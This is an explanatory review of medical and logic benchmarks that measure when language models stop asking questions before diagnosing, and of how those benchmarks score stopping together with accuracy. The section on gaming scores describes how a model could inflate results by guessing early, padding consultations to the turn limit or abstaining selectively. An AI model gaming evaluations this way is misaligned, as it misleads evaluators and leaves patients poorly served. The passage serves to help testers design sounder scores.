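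An animal-guessing game illustrates k. The model knows that the animal can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. To be sure of telling all four apart, it needs to know whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers, so k is 3. If the animal is a shark, one answer is enough, because none of the others has gills. Huang and colleagues say that a penguin takes all three answers, to exclude the fish, the mammal and the reptile. That is true only if the model asks about feathers last, since a "yes" to feathers would identify the penguin. A turtle is a better example, because it takes all three answers in any order. Some sharks lay eggs, so a "yes" to eggs excludes only the dolphin.

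The point at which the model has enough information therefore depends on the hidden answer and the model's questions, so the program calculates it separately for each conversation. Each logic problem runs twice with the same opening facts, once where Alice has the trait and once where she doesn't. A model that always guesses the more likely answer will get one of the two wrong.

### Noticing that something is missing

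In one test on the logic problems, 17 models had to say how many facts were missing, from none to four, or that they were not sure. They chose "none" only 0.6% of the time, but they were much worse at estimating the number. GPT-5 was right in 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50.0% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, the models could choose from two lower numbers and two higher ones, yet they underestimated more than four times as often as they overestimated.

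All of these problems had something missing, so the test does not show whether the models could recognise a complete one. Knowing only that something is missing seems to help very little. Huang and colleagues searched the reasoning that the models wrote before asking their first question. Naming the particular facts needed was clearly associated with reaching final sufficiency, but remarks such as "need more information" had almost no association with it.

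However, a model does not have to plan all its questions in advance. At k = 3, GPT-5 named exactly the designated set of missing facts in only 17.5% of problems, but it reached final sufficiency in 95.5% of conversations when it could ask one question at a time.

### Early and late stops in logic and gene regulation

The table shows how each model's 400 conversations on the logic problems with k = 3 ended. Those counted as ending without enough information include any that reached the unannounced cap of ten turns. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 and Qwen3 models now have successors.

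| Model | Ended without enough information (%) | Stopped as soon as it had enough (%) | Kept asking after it had enough (%) | Right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5 | 14.0 | 81.5 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.2 | 6.8 | 79.0 | 93.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18.2 | 8.5 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.0 | 9.0 | 47.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.5 | 13.5 | 27.0 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.5 | 4.2 | 23.3 | 61.8 |

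Qwen3-30B was right in 61.8% of conversations but had enough information in only 27.5%. Its accuracy is close to the 64% or so it would get by answering correctly whenever it had enough information and guessing by coin toss otherwise.

The stronger models mostly stopped late. GPT-5 asked 4.7 questions on average, although three well-chosen ones are always enough. The instructions were to use as few questions as possible, but there was no penalty for extra ones. Some of the delay may also be a failure of reasoning. The answer can depend on a chain of four or more rules, so a model may have all the facts it needs but not yet have inferred the answer.

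Whether a model stops too early evidently depends a lot on the kind of problem, just as GPT-5.6's stopping point in CLIMB depended on the format of the questions. In the gene-regulation problems, each gene is on or off, and rules determine how the genes affect one another. One version asks for the final state of a single gene. With k = 3, GPT-5 reached final sufficiency in 60.0% of these conversations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95.5%. In the logic problems, the figures were 95.5% for GPT-5 and 38.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

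Models that asked more questions tended to reach final sufficiency more often, especially when more facts were missing. Across models, the correlation between the average number of turns and final sufficiency rose from 0.19 at k = 1 to 0.66 at k = 3 in the logic problems. In the gene-regulation problems with k = 4, it was 0.77 when models had to identify the final state of the whole network and 0.97 when they had to identify that of one gene. For 12 of 14 models, a poor first question made little difference if the second found a needed fact. Their rate of final sufficiency was within five percentage points of the rate when the first question found one.

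Ravenda and colleagues compared different consultations by the same model and found that longer ones were slightly more likely to end in a wrong diagnosis. Huang and colleagues instead compared different models on problems with the same k. Neither comparison can show that a particular model would do better if it asked more questions.

### Rejecting early answers

An experiment on the logic problems with k = 3 comes closer to testing that. The program rejected any answer given before the third question and told the model to ask a question instead. The model could ask any question, and after three it could answer even if all of them had been useless.

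| Model | Final sufficiency, normal (%) | Final sufficiency, early answers rejected (%) | Average turns, normal | Average turns, early answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0 | 65.7 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5 | 53.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81.8 | 82.5 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 88.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

Final sufficiency rose by 9.7 points for Qwen3-4B and 25.7 points for Qwen3-30B. The changes for gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5-mini were not statistically significant, perhaps because these models already seldom tried to answer before the third question.

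The gains do not show that the Qwen models can judge for themselves when to stop. Huang and colleagues caution that the model learns from a rejection that its information is insufficient, which it would not normally be told. The rule also reveals something about k. The models asked more extra questions than the rule required, which suggests that a rejection made them more cautious for the rest of the conversation. Models got no such hint from MedEVM's Natural Gate, because it removed the blocked answer from the conversation.

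Even with a required minimum number of questions, Qwen3-30B ended almost half its conversations without enough information. The minimum prevents the most obvious premature stops but cannot ensure that the questions are useful.

In the normal condition, the models' instructions also told them that the initial facts were insufficient and that they had to ask questions before answering. When Huang and colleagues removed this reminder, Qwen3-4B's final sufficiency fell by 14.1 points in the logic problems, and Qwen3-30B's fell by 13.7 points in the gene-regulation problems. GPT-5-mini's did not change measurably in either set of problems. Patients' opening complaints don't include such a reminder, so the smaller models' ordinary scores probably overstate how well they would decide to keep asking questions in a consultation.

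### Diagnostic pathways and the order of questions

The medical part, ClinGuide-MT, uses 59 diagnostic algorithms from textbooks and clinical guidelines. Each is a decision tree in which one finding determines what to ask next. In an example on Huang and colleagues' project page, a 35-year-old has arm pain. It is worst in the hand, so the next question is whether the fingers change colour in the cold. They don't, so the question after that is whether a finger clicks or catches when it bends. It does, and the diagnosis is trigger finger.

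To make a problem, the researchers hide the last k findings on a path and give the model the earlier ones. The model does not see the tree. It also receives the permitted questions, some of which come from unrelated trees, and the possible recommendations, which include diagnoses, treatments and follow-up tests. A language model plays the patient.

For these problems, Huang and colleagues report how many of the hidden findings the model asked for and whether it asked in the order of the pathway, but not final sufficiency. With three hidden findings and ten irrelevant questions on the list, GPT-5-mini asked for all three findings in 121 of 362 conversations.

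The next table covers only conversations in which the model obtained all three findings.

| Model | Right recommendation, pathway order | Right recommendation, another order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0% of 61 | 61.7% of 60 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.6% of 23 | 50.0% of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.6% of 22 | 40.0% of 45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.1% of 23 | 26.0% of 50 |

All four models were less accurate when they asked questions in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues conclude that the wrong order lowers accuracy, but the models chose the order themselves. A model that knows the pathway is likely both to ask in the right order and to interpret the answers correctly, so that knowledge could explain much of the difference in accuracy.

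A further experiment supports that explanation. When GPT-5-mini received all 59 decision trees, its overall accuracy rose from 55.7% to 88.4%, and it obtained all three findings in 258 of 366 conversations. Among those 258, it was right 97.9% of the time when it obtained the findings in the pathway order and 93.3% when it obtained them in another order. The gap shrank from about 20 points to less than five, although the findings came out of order in only 15 conversations. To isolate the effect of order, a test would have to give a model the same findings in different orders, as Feng and colleagues did with the MedEVM cases.

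### Guessing from the opening information

Without the trees, GPT-5-mini also gave the right recommendation in about half of the conversations where it had missed at least one needed finding. Guessing can succeed even more often on medical exam questions. Huang and colleagues measured this using the cases from MediQ, where a model normally asks questions until it is confident enough to choose an option. They gave Qwen3-30B only the opening information and the answer options, and required it to answer without asking any questions.

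Given only the opening, which contains little more than the patient's age, sex and main complaint, Qwen3-30B was right in 69% of the dermatology cases and 58% to 60% of the MedQA cases. With the whole record, it was right in 91% of the dermatology cases and 86% to 88% of the MedQA cases.

These results limit how much premature stopping can lower accuracy. Let g be a model's accuracy from the opening information, F its accuracy with the whole record, and s the share of consultations in which it gathers enough evidence. If partial evidence is no better than the opening, and all cases are equally difficult, then:

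expected accuracy = (1 − s) × g + s × F

On the MedQA test cases, g is 58% and F is 86%. A model that stopped too early in half of its consultations would be right in 72% of cases, and one that never asked anything would be right in 58%. Accuracy can therefore fall by at most 28 points, even if every stop is premature.

The answer options explain part of this. In *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), Llama-3-70B was right 46.3% of the time when given a question and its options but no information about the patient. In *MedRoundsQA*, most of the models' apparent accuracy came from exploiting the options. Models may also remember the questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the strongest of 12 models could reconstruct about 25% of hidden medical exam questions from the four options alone.

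An opening taken from a finished case report may also already point towards the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared benchmark summaries with reconstructions of what was known when the patient arrived. The summaries raised diagnostic accuracy by about ten points.

Qwen3-30B had to answer, so its score measures how guessable the cases are, not whether it would choose to stop there. Models may behave better when they can decline to answer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed the context from 100 MedQA questions and added a "not enough information" option. Claude Opus 4.8 chose that option 80 times, but the instructions had drawn attention to it, and the model still gave confident wrong answers to the other 20 questions.

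Testers can make guessing harder by removing the answer options, as Ravenda and colleagues did. Their doctor model starts from a one-sentence referral and has to name the disease without a list to choose from. Testers can also follow the design of the paired Alice problems by giving several patients the same opening complaint but different diseases. If the complaint were chest pain, a model that always guessed the most common cause would fail most of the cases.

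### How far exact rules resemble clinical uncertainty

Final sufficiency, like MedEVM's boundary, classes every possibility as either open or excluded, however unlikely it is. In the arm-pain pathway, the absence of colour changes in the cold rules out Raynaud's, a circulation disorder, but a real patient might have forgotten an episode or have two conditions at once.

The diagnostic pathways share this difficulty. Their endpoints are exact because the people who wrote them decided which findings should settle a case. The researchers checked their versions against the textbook, and a clinical expert reviewed ten of them, but these checks confirm only that the researchers copied the pathways faithfully. A patient whose disease is missing from the tree would still reach one of its recommendations.

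Huang and colleagues acknowledge two other simplifications. All questions cost the same, and every problem has a set of facts that will settle it, whereas some clinical questions have no available answer. Ravenda and colleagues use cases that are more realistic in this respect, because tests that the original physicians never performed are unavailable. A physician who can't get an answer may have to treat on a provisional diagnosis, refer the patient or wait. MT-InfoSeek does not test whether a model can recognise that further questions won't help.

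The replies are artificial too. In the logic and gene-regulation problems, the program normally gives whichever truthful answer rules out the fewest possibilities. This choice does not explain the main result, because final sufficiency still fell by 25 to 42 points between k = 1 and k = 4 when the researchers repeated the gene-regulation problems with random or helpful answers.

If a model answers a logic problem with exact rules before the facts determine the answer, nobody can argue that it reasonably judged the remaining doubt too small to matter. But doing well on such problems is not good evidence that a model will investigate patients well. With three missing facts, GPT-5 reached final sufficiency in 95.5% of the logic conversations, compared with 40.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash did better on the diagnostic pathways with three hidden findings and ten irrelevant questions, where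 it asked for 87.4% of the needed findings and was right in 77.8% of cases, compared with 78.6% and 67.3% for GPT-5.

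## OncoRounds and CLIMB: whether more evidence improves the diagnosis

In MT-InfoSeek, some small models were more likely to gather enough information when the program made them ask at least three questions. Two medical experiments from 2026 gave seemingly conflicting results on whether gathering more information also improves a diagnosis. In OncoRounds, the models that obtained more of the available data were more accurate, but in CLIMB, making models continue when they would have stopped did not improve their diagnoses.

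Both results can be true, because OncoRounds compares different models, while CLIMB compares the same model before and after extra questions.

### OncoRounds: 32 models and 20 blood-cancer cases

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested models released between December 2024 and February 2026, most of which now have successors. A haematologist wrote the 20 cases from scratch so that the models could not have seen them in training. Most of the patients had relapsed, had not responded to treatment, or had already had a transplant.

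Each case has three rounds. The first is an outpatient clinic visit, where blood counts and bedside imaging are available. The second takes place in hospital and adds biopsies and scans. The third adds genetic results and details of earlier treatment. On each turn, the model either requests one item or ends the round by giving a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% on a measure that averages these three parts, and the mean was 56.3%. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini did the grading. They agreed well with a haematologist, but GPT-5 Mini was also one of the models tested and had the highest average score in the first two rounds.

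| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per case | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained (%) | 56.8 | 56.7 | 25.7 |
| Diagnosis fully right (%) | 48.7 | 44.6 | 41.6 |
| Diagnosis partly right (%) | 34.3 | 48.7 | 46.8 |
| Diagnosis wrong (%) | 17.0 | 6.7 | 11.6 |

In the last round, several models made only one or two requests and never looked at genetic results that should have determined the treatment. The correct diagnosis in that round usually included those results, so this is good evidence that the models stopped too early.

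### Why the correlation does not show that asking more helps

Across the 32 models, those that obtained a larger share of the data tended to be more accurate overall (R = 0.69). Differences in that share statistically account for about half of the variation in accuracy between models (R² = 0.48).

A model that knows more medicine will probably request more of the right tests and interpret the results better. Suppose one model obtains 40% of the data and scores 45%, while a stronger one obtains 60% and scores 65%. If the weaker model had to obtain 60%, it might still score 45%, because it might not understand the additional results.

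Some models also depart from the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B made almost the same number of requests, 4.3 and 4.1 per round, but scored 64.8% and 40.2%. GLM 4.7 made 5.6 requests per round and scored 50.3%. The number of requests is only a rough guide to the data obtained, since 41% of requests returned nothing new. Long and colleagues also found that a model with strong diagnostic reasoning does not necessarily gather information effectively.

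Ravenda and colleagues found that longer consultations were not associated with higher accuracy across their seven models, but the most accurate model, GLM 5.3 Flash, ordered far more tests than the others. The amount of evidence a model obtains may therefore matter more than the number of turns it takes.

The share of data obtained also counts every item equally. A model that ordered every available test would score 100%, even if the third result had settled the diagnosis.

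### How often early errors persisted

Braitsch and colleagues compared the first and last diagnoses in 630 model-case pairs. The first diagnosis was not fully right in 323 pairs, and in 212 of these (65.6%) the last one still wasn't. Some models did much better than others. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

The researchers attribute the persistent errors to anchoring, in which a diagnostician holds on to a first impression. They write that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate at which right ones survived. But their figures are 65.6% for wrong diagnoses and 49.2% for right ones, so the rate for wrong diagnoses was only about a third higher.

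Models often lost marks after a right first diagnosis because the reference answers became more specific. For one 71-year-old man, "myelodysplastic syndrome", a bone marrow disorder, was enough in the first round. By the third, models had to name relapsed acute myeloid leukaemia, its subtype, its chromosome changes and its risk category. Of the 29 models that were right at first, 26 were not fully right at the end. Most of the models that lost marks this way still named the right broad disease.

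The last diagnosis was not fully correct in 65.6% of the pairs that began with an error and in 50.8% of those that began correctly. Weak models and hard cases could produce that 15-point difference without anchoring. The 65.6% also includes diagnoses that improved from wrong to partly right.

The models' written reasoning provides little further evidence of early stopping. Claude Opus 4.6 checked 1,008 rounds from the 17 models that disclosed their full reasoning and found faults in only 89. The most common were anchoring, premature closure and search satisficing (also called satisfaction of search). The researchers had told Claude not to count incomplete investigations, which they measured separately.

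### CLIMB: making a model continue after it stops

In CLIMB, Kesmen and colleagues tested more directly whether extra questions help. The patients have one to four conditions at once, and the doctor model does not know how many. The cases come from DDXPlus and from ePOCT+, a set of decision rules for treating sick children. There are 200 patients from each source for each number of conditions.

One score is the share of patients for whom the model names exactly the right set of conditions. On average across the four groups, none of the six models did so in more than 10% of consultations. A more forgiving score, the Jaccard index, measures overlap:

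overlap = diagnoses in both the model's set and the true set / diagnoses in either set

Suppose a patient has influenza and a middle-ear infection, and the model names influenza and bronchitis. The two sets contain three different diagnoses and share one, so the overlap is 1/3. If further questions lead the model to add the ear infection, the overlap rises to 2/3. If it adds sinusitis instead, the overlap falls to 1/4.

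The experiment on stopping used 50 DDXPlus patients for each number of conditions and worked as follows:

1. When the doctor model first gave a diagnosis, the program recorded it and the number of questions asked. This was the natural stop.
2. The program deleted the diagnosis from the conversation and told the model to keep questioning the patient, up to a total of 20 questions.
3. For every turn, a separate call to the same model read the conversation up to that point and listed the diagnoses that the evidence supported. These lists, called probes, never went back into the conversation, so they could not influence the next question.

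GPT-5.6 stopped at a median of seven questions. By the twentieth question, its answers to the probes included an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions, 1.4 for those with three, and 1.9 for those with four. The diagnoses it added after its natural stop were mostly wrong, and the overlap between its diagnoses and the true set did not rise.

Four open models behaved similarly, although their natural stops came later and may have depended on where the question counter appeared. Between the natural stop and the last forced question, the probes' F1 score fell slightly for three of the models and rose slightly for Qwen3.8-Flash. Extra questions seemed to worsen the diagnosis for patients with only one condition. The open models' probes named that condition and no others in 25% of cases after three questions, but in 15% by the end.

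Kesmen and colleagues also avoided measuring progress by whether the true diagnosis had appeared in at least one probe. That measure is misleading because a model that makes more lists will eventually name more diseases by chance. After the natural stop, the share of true diagnoses that had appeared at least once rose by 6.6 percentage points, but the share of similar wrong diagnoses also rose, by 6.1 points.

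This is better evidence than a correlation between models, because the model and the patient stay the same. However, the extra questions come from a model that was already trying to give a diagnosis. Across its 200 consultations, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to give one 1,126 times when it should have been asking a question. A model that was still uncertain might have chosen better questions. Kesmen and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the result may not hold for models that reason before each question.

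The experiment therefore shows that these models gained little from asking more questions, though other evidence might still have helped. In MedEVM, described in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, blocking early answers raised accuracy considerably, but the model received the decisive evidence without having to ask for it.

### An earlier plateau in AMIE

In an older experiment, accuracy also stopped improving partway through a consultation. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) tested AMIE, a Google system for medical conversations, against 20 primary care physicians. Actors played the patients in 149 scenarios, and all consultations took place by text chat.

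Tu and colleagues cut the finished conversations off at various points and had AMIE diagnose from each shortened version. The chance that the right diagnosis was among AMIE's top three levelled off within the first ten turns, both for its own conversations and for the physicians'. The researchers take this as a sign that AMIE and the physicians had both obtained the necessary information early.

The plateau could also have occurred because the later questions were poor or because the later turns went to advice and treatment. The average can also level off even if a minority of patients had a decisive symptom that came up only at turn 15. And the analysis does not show when the physicians themselves could have stopped, because AMIE made all the diagnoses.

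A second comparison separated gathering evidence from interpreting it. AMIE was about as accurate when it diagnosed from the physicians' conversations as from its own, and more accurate than the physicians in both cases. The physicians had evidently gathered evidence about as useful as AMIE's, so AMIE's advantage came from interpreting it better.

### Stopping the search after one diagnosis

CLIMB's patients with several conditions provide a test of satisfaction of search. The instructions tell the doctor models not to stop after finding one likely disease. The models listed more diagnoses for patients with more conditions, but the number of correct diagnoses rose much less, and their consultations were hardly longer.

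To see which conditions the models missed, Kesmen and colleagues created 195 patients who each had two equally severe diseases. GPT-5.6 diagnosed each patient in two consultations, one starting with findings from one disease and the second with findings from the other. It named the disease presented first in 65% of consultations and the other disease in 32%. It named both in 17% and only the one presented first in 47%.

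The researchers then tried opening consultations with two symptoms that both diseases can cause, instead of two that pointed only to the first. In 97 patients, this raised the share of consultations in which GPT-5.6 named the second disease from 37% to 51%. The share in which it named both rose only from 27% to 32%, which could be due to chance. The model therefore seems to have often replaced the first disease with the second instead of naming both.

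The open models' ordinary consultations suggest that their choice of questions was part of the problem. When a patient's two diseases were equally severe, the one behind the opening complaint appeared in the probes more often than the other, by 8 percentage points at the start and 16 at the natural stop. The second figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2 to 29 points. The probes used only the conversation, so the difference probably grew because the doctor model had asked mainly about the disease behind the complaint. The difference remained even after the forced questions.

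### Better questions and a better reader

Comparing GPT-5.6 with a decision tree separates the quality of the questions from the quality of the diagnosis. Kesmen and colleagues trained the tree on 10,752 synthetic patients to choose the question that most reduced uncertainty about the diagnosis. The tree and GPT-5.6 questioned the same 336 patients, half with one respiratory disease and half with two. Both chose from the menu of 49 questions, where GPT-5.6 almost always asked the maximum of 20.

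The researchers gave each set of answers to GPT-5.6 in a fresh conversation and to a simple statistical model, which they call the fixed reader. They also gave both of them the full record (the answers to every question on the menu). The table shows how often each named exactly the right set of diseases.

| Evidence | GPT-5.6, one disease (%) | GPT-5.6, two diseases (%) | Fixed reader, one disease (%) | Fixed reader, two diseases (%) |
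|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's questions | 32.7 | 13.7 | 73.8 | 45.8 |
| The tree's questions | 47.0 | 23.2 | 89.3 | 73.2 |
| Full record | 42.3 | 26.2 | 85.7 | 78.6 |

GPT-5.6 asked less informative questions than the tree. For patients with two diseases, each of its questions provided about 0.26 bits, compared with 0.53 for the tree's. But its score suffered more from how it interpreted the answers. Giving GPT-5.6 the tree's evidence raised its score for these patients by 9.5 points, while having the fixed reader interpret GPT-5.6's own evidence raised the score by 32.1 points.

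GPT-5.6 often gave the wrong diagnosis even with the full record. It found 78% of the diseases in patients who had two, but it also added an average of 0.77 wrong ones per patient, so its complete answer was right 26.2% of the time. In the main set of DDXPlus patients, GPT-5.6 used the full record to name exactly the right conditions in 30% of cases with one condition, 10% with two, 3.5% with three and 0.5% with four. A similar statistical model scored between 79% and 99.5%, so the records nearly always contained enough information.

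This comparison somewhat favors the statistical models. They were trained on thousands of patients generated by the same program as the test patients, so they could learn how that program combines diseases and symptoms. GPT-5.6 had only general medical knowledge. The gap would probably be smaller with real patients.

The fixed reader's results also suggest why forced questions did not help GPT-5.6. Given the first eight answers GPT-5.6 obtained, the reader named the exact set of diseases for 50% of patients with one disease and 17% of those with two. Given all 20 answers, these figures rose to 73.8% and 45.8%, so GPT-5.6's later questions produced useful evidence, though slowly. GPT-5.6 may also have obtained useful answers in the forced consultations but failed to interpret them. This is only a plausible explanation, because those consultations had different patients and no menu.

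### How much depends on choosing the right facts

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) separated the number of facts from their quality. DeepSeek V3.2 requested evidence in 181 cases that it could diagnose correctly from the whole record. Its accuracy was 33.1% after three requests, 42.0% after six, 49.7% after nine and 52.5% after 12, so most of the gain came by the ninth request. More requests helped here, perhaps because they were counted from the start of the case rather than from the point where the model wanted to stop.

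Only 58.7% of the requests produced a new fact. A quarter repeated information the model already had, and the rest matched nothing in the record.

Ling then showed the model everything in each case except the diagnosis and had it rank the facts by usefulness. With the average of 3.5 facts it had obtained from six requests, the model's accuracy was 42.0%. With the same number of facts from the top of its ranking, its accuracy was 70.7%. Ling also added the highest-ranked fact the model had missed to cases it had misdiagnosed. This corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding a different fact from the same case.

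The model chose the ranked facts after seeing the results, so no doctor could match its selection. A scan that reveals a tumour looks like an excellent choice afterwards, but the doctor has to order it without knowing what it will show. The comparison therefore overstates how much better the model could have done by choosing its requests well.

### Telling early stopping from poor questions and misreading

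The length of a consultation does not reliably show what went wrong. *DIPSY* (2026), a study of simulated psychiatric interviews, describes one in which the doctor model had the right list of candidate diagnoses from turn 5. It still used all 20 turns, and many of its later questions could not help it choose between the candidates. In another interview, the model kept asking questions that confirmed major depression and ignored evidence against it. It collected enough supporting evidence to get a perfect evidence score, but the diagnosis was wrong.

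A tester could separate the possible errors by combining CLIMB's two experiments. The doctor model would question a patient until it wanted to stop and then continue. A separate diagnostician, the reader, would diagnose from the conversation at the natural stop and again at the end. It would also diagnose from a better questioner's conversation with the same patient. If the doctor model's own diagnosis was wrong, the reader's results would point to the cause:

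| Likely error | Reader at the natural stop | Reader after the extra questions | Reader with a better questioner's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping too early | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Asking the wrong things | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Misreading the evidence | Right | Right | Right |

To ensure the reader is reliable, the tester should use only cases that the reader can diagnose correctly from the full record. The tester should also check whether the doctor model corrects its own diagnosis after the extra questions. If the extra answers correct the reader's diagnosis but not the doctor model's, the doctor model stopped too early and would also have misread the evidence it missed.

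None of these studies carried out the whole procedure. Braitsch and colleagues neither made models continue nor exchanged their evidence. Ravenda and colleagues exchanged whole conversations but did not make any model continue. Kesmen and colleagues did both, but in separate experiments, and GPT-5.6 almost never stopped early in the evidence-exchange experiment.

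## How to score stopping together with accuracy

Exchanging evidence between a doctor model and a separate reader can show why a consultation went wrong, but not how heavily to penalize stopping too early compared with stopping too late. A tester who wants to rank models has to choose that weighting, and each benchmark's scoring rule already sets one, often implicitly.

### What each design misses

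The table compares the main designs. For designs where the fourth column lists the model's own judgement, the tester cannot independently check whether the model stopped at the right time.

| Design | Who controls the evidence | Who ends the consultation | What counts as sufficient | What happens at the limit | What the main score misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUNDS-Bench | Model | Model, or a limit of 10 turns | The model's own judgement | Forced diagnosis | Needless turns, and early stops with plausible citations |
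| AgentClinic | Model | Model, or a limit of 20 turns | The model's own judgement | A missing diagnosis lowers accuracy | Needless turns and lucky guesses |
| MeDxAgent and MoBayes | System | Program, at a confidence threshold or a turn limit | Stated or calculated probability | Forced diagnosis in MeDxAgent, abstention in MoBayes | Overconfident stops that happen to be right |
| SDBench | Model | Model | The model's own judgement | One version of MAI-DxO has a spending cap | Cheap lucky guesses, and needless questions within a visit |
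| MINT | Tester | The case ends with its last piece of evidence | No marked point | Published accuracy omits unanswered cases | Whether an early answer was justified |
| MedEVM | Tester | Model, with its first answer | One of ten candidates remains | A missing answer is a failure | How early a premature stop came |
| MT-InfoSeek | Model | Model, or an unannounced limit of 10 turns | Only one answer fits the known facts | The conversation ends | Needless questions, if the tester reports only final sufficiency |
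| CLIMB | Model | Model, or a limit of 20 questions | The model's own judgement | Forced diagnosis | Needless questions |
| KlinikeBench | Model | Model, or a limit of 32 turns | Clinicians' list of required questions and actions | Forced diagnosis | Needless questions |

Most of these scores change little when a model stops late. MedEVM counts both premature and delayed stops, but the model doesn't choose what evidence it receives. MT-InfoSeek lets the model choose its questions and can classify each ending as early or late, but it uses logic puzzles, where a program can calculate the right stopping point. For patients, clinicians would have to judge separately for every conversation when the model had enough evidence, because each model gathers different facts.

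### Three models under three scoring rules

Suppose three models each question the same ten patients, with a limit of ten turns. In every case, the evidence becomes sufficient at turn 6.

- Model A always stops at turn 3 and is right in 7 cases.
- Model B stops at turn 6 in half of the cases and at turn 7 in the other half, and is right in 7.
- Model C always uses all ten turns and is right in 8.

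One possible score is plain accuracy. Another is accuracy minus 0.04 for every turn. A third subtracts the same amount per turn from supported accuracy, which counts a correct diagnosis only if the model had gathered enough evidence to justify it.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.80** |
| Accuracy minus 0.04 per turn | **0.58** | 0.44 | 0.40 |
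| Supported accuracy minus 0.04 per turn | −0.12 | **0.44** | 0.40 |

Model B averages 6.5 turns, so its penalty is 0.26. Model A's penalty is only 0.12, but all its correct diagnoses came before turn 6, so none of them counts under the last rule.

Each model ranks first under one rule, with no change in its behaviour, because the rules weight errors and delay differently. With a penalty of 0.04 per turn, 25 extra turns cancel out one correct diagnosis. Over the ten cases, Model C takes 35 more turns than Model B and gets one more diagnosis right, so it ranks above Model B only if the penalty is below 1/35, or about 0.029. The extra turns are justified if they are questions and the additional diagnosis is a cancer, but not if they are biopsies and the disease is mild.

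With plain accuracy, a per-turn penalty of any size can't put Model B ahead of Model A, because both are right equally often and Model A takes fewer turns. Model A would still come first if the penalty applied only to turns after the evidence became sufficient, with 0.70 against 0.68 for Model B and 0.64 for Model C. This version seems fairer because it doesn't penalize necessary questions. Model B overtakes Model A only when the score also requires sufficient evidence.

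That requirement is a strong judgement, because it gives Model A no credit for seven patients who got the right diagnosis and might benefit from it. A tester could instead give partial credit for a correct but unsupported diagnosis. If that credit were more than 80% of the credit for a supported one, Model A would again rank above Model B at a charge of 0.04.

### How a model can game each score

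By guessing early, a model can game any score that combines accuracy with a penalty for turns or tests, including the cost per correct diagnosis that one could calculate from SDBench's accuracy and cost frontier. Guessing early works best when the opening information reveals the diagnosis, as it often does in exam questions. Requiring supporting evidence removes the advantage, but only if someone other than the model decides what is sufficient. A model can still game ROUNDS-Bench's fully supported accuracy this way because it picks its own supporting findings.

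As another defence, Hu and colleagues propose testing models on paired cases, where one version contains enough information to answer and the other does not. The tester records the model's confidence and whether it answers, asks for clarification or abstains. If a pair counts only when the model handles both versions correctly, a model that always answers scores zero because it mishandles every incomplete version. A model that always abstains also scores zero, because it mishandles every complete version.

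A model can do well on plain accuracy, final sufficiency and the rate of premature stops by always asking questions until it reaches the turn limit. Needless questions don't worsen any of these measures, and final sufficiency can only rise with more evidence. Penalizing each turn discourages this strategy, as does counting delayed stops. A low turn limit hides it by cutting every consultation short.

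A model can often raise its accuracy among diagnosed cases and lower its rate of premature stops by abstaining more. If it diagnosed only the two easiest of the ten patients, both after turn 6, it could score perfectly on both measures while leaving eight patients without a diagnosis. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared five models working alone on MedEVM. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of early answers and the highest rate of missing answers.

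A penalty for wrong diagnoses can limit both guessing and needless abstention. The same reasoning sets the threshold for referring a patient. If a correct diagnosis earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong diagnosis loses 4, the model should diagnose only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. With no penalty, as in plain accuracy, it should always guess. The instructions should state the penalty so that the model can take it into account.

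A model that stops at a fixed turn can also appear to judge the evidence well. In the invented example, a model that always stopped at turn 6 would have perfect timing, so the ten cases cannot show that Model B assesses the evidence at all. Suppose instead that the evidence becomes sufficient at turn 3 in half of the cases and at turn 9 in the rest. A model that stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient takes six turns on average. A model that always stops at turn 6 has the same average, but it stops too early in half of the cases and too late in the other half.

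*CaRT* (2025), a paper on training models to recognise when they have enough information, uses a similar comparison. Its baseline stops every medical conversation at the trained model's average stopping point. A separate model then makes diagnoses from both sets of shortened conversations. If the trained model's stopping points lead to more correct diagnoses, the gain comes from better timing, because both sets have the same average length.

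### A single score or separate figures

Separate figures for the three invented models show directly how they differ. Model C never stops before the limit, so its diagnoses count as forced.

| Figure, out of ten cases | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Premature stops | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed stops | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Forced endings | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

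A hospital that worries most about missed disease can choose Model C, and one with long queues can choose Model B. Anyone who disagrees with the tester's penalty per turn can apply a different one if the tester also reports the number of turns. Readers couldn't make these choices or adjustments from a single score of 0.44.

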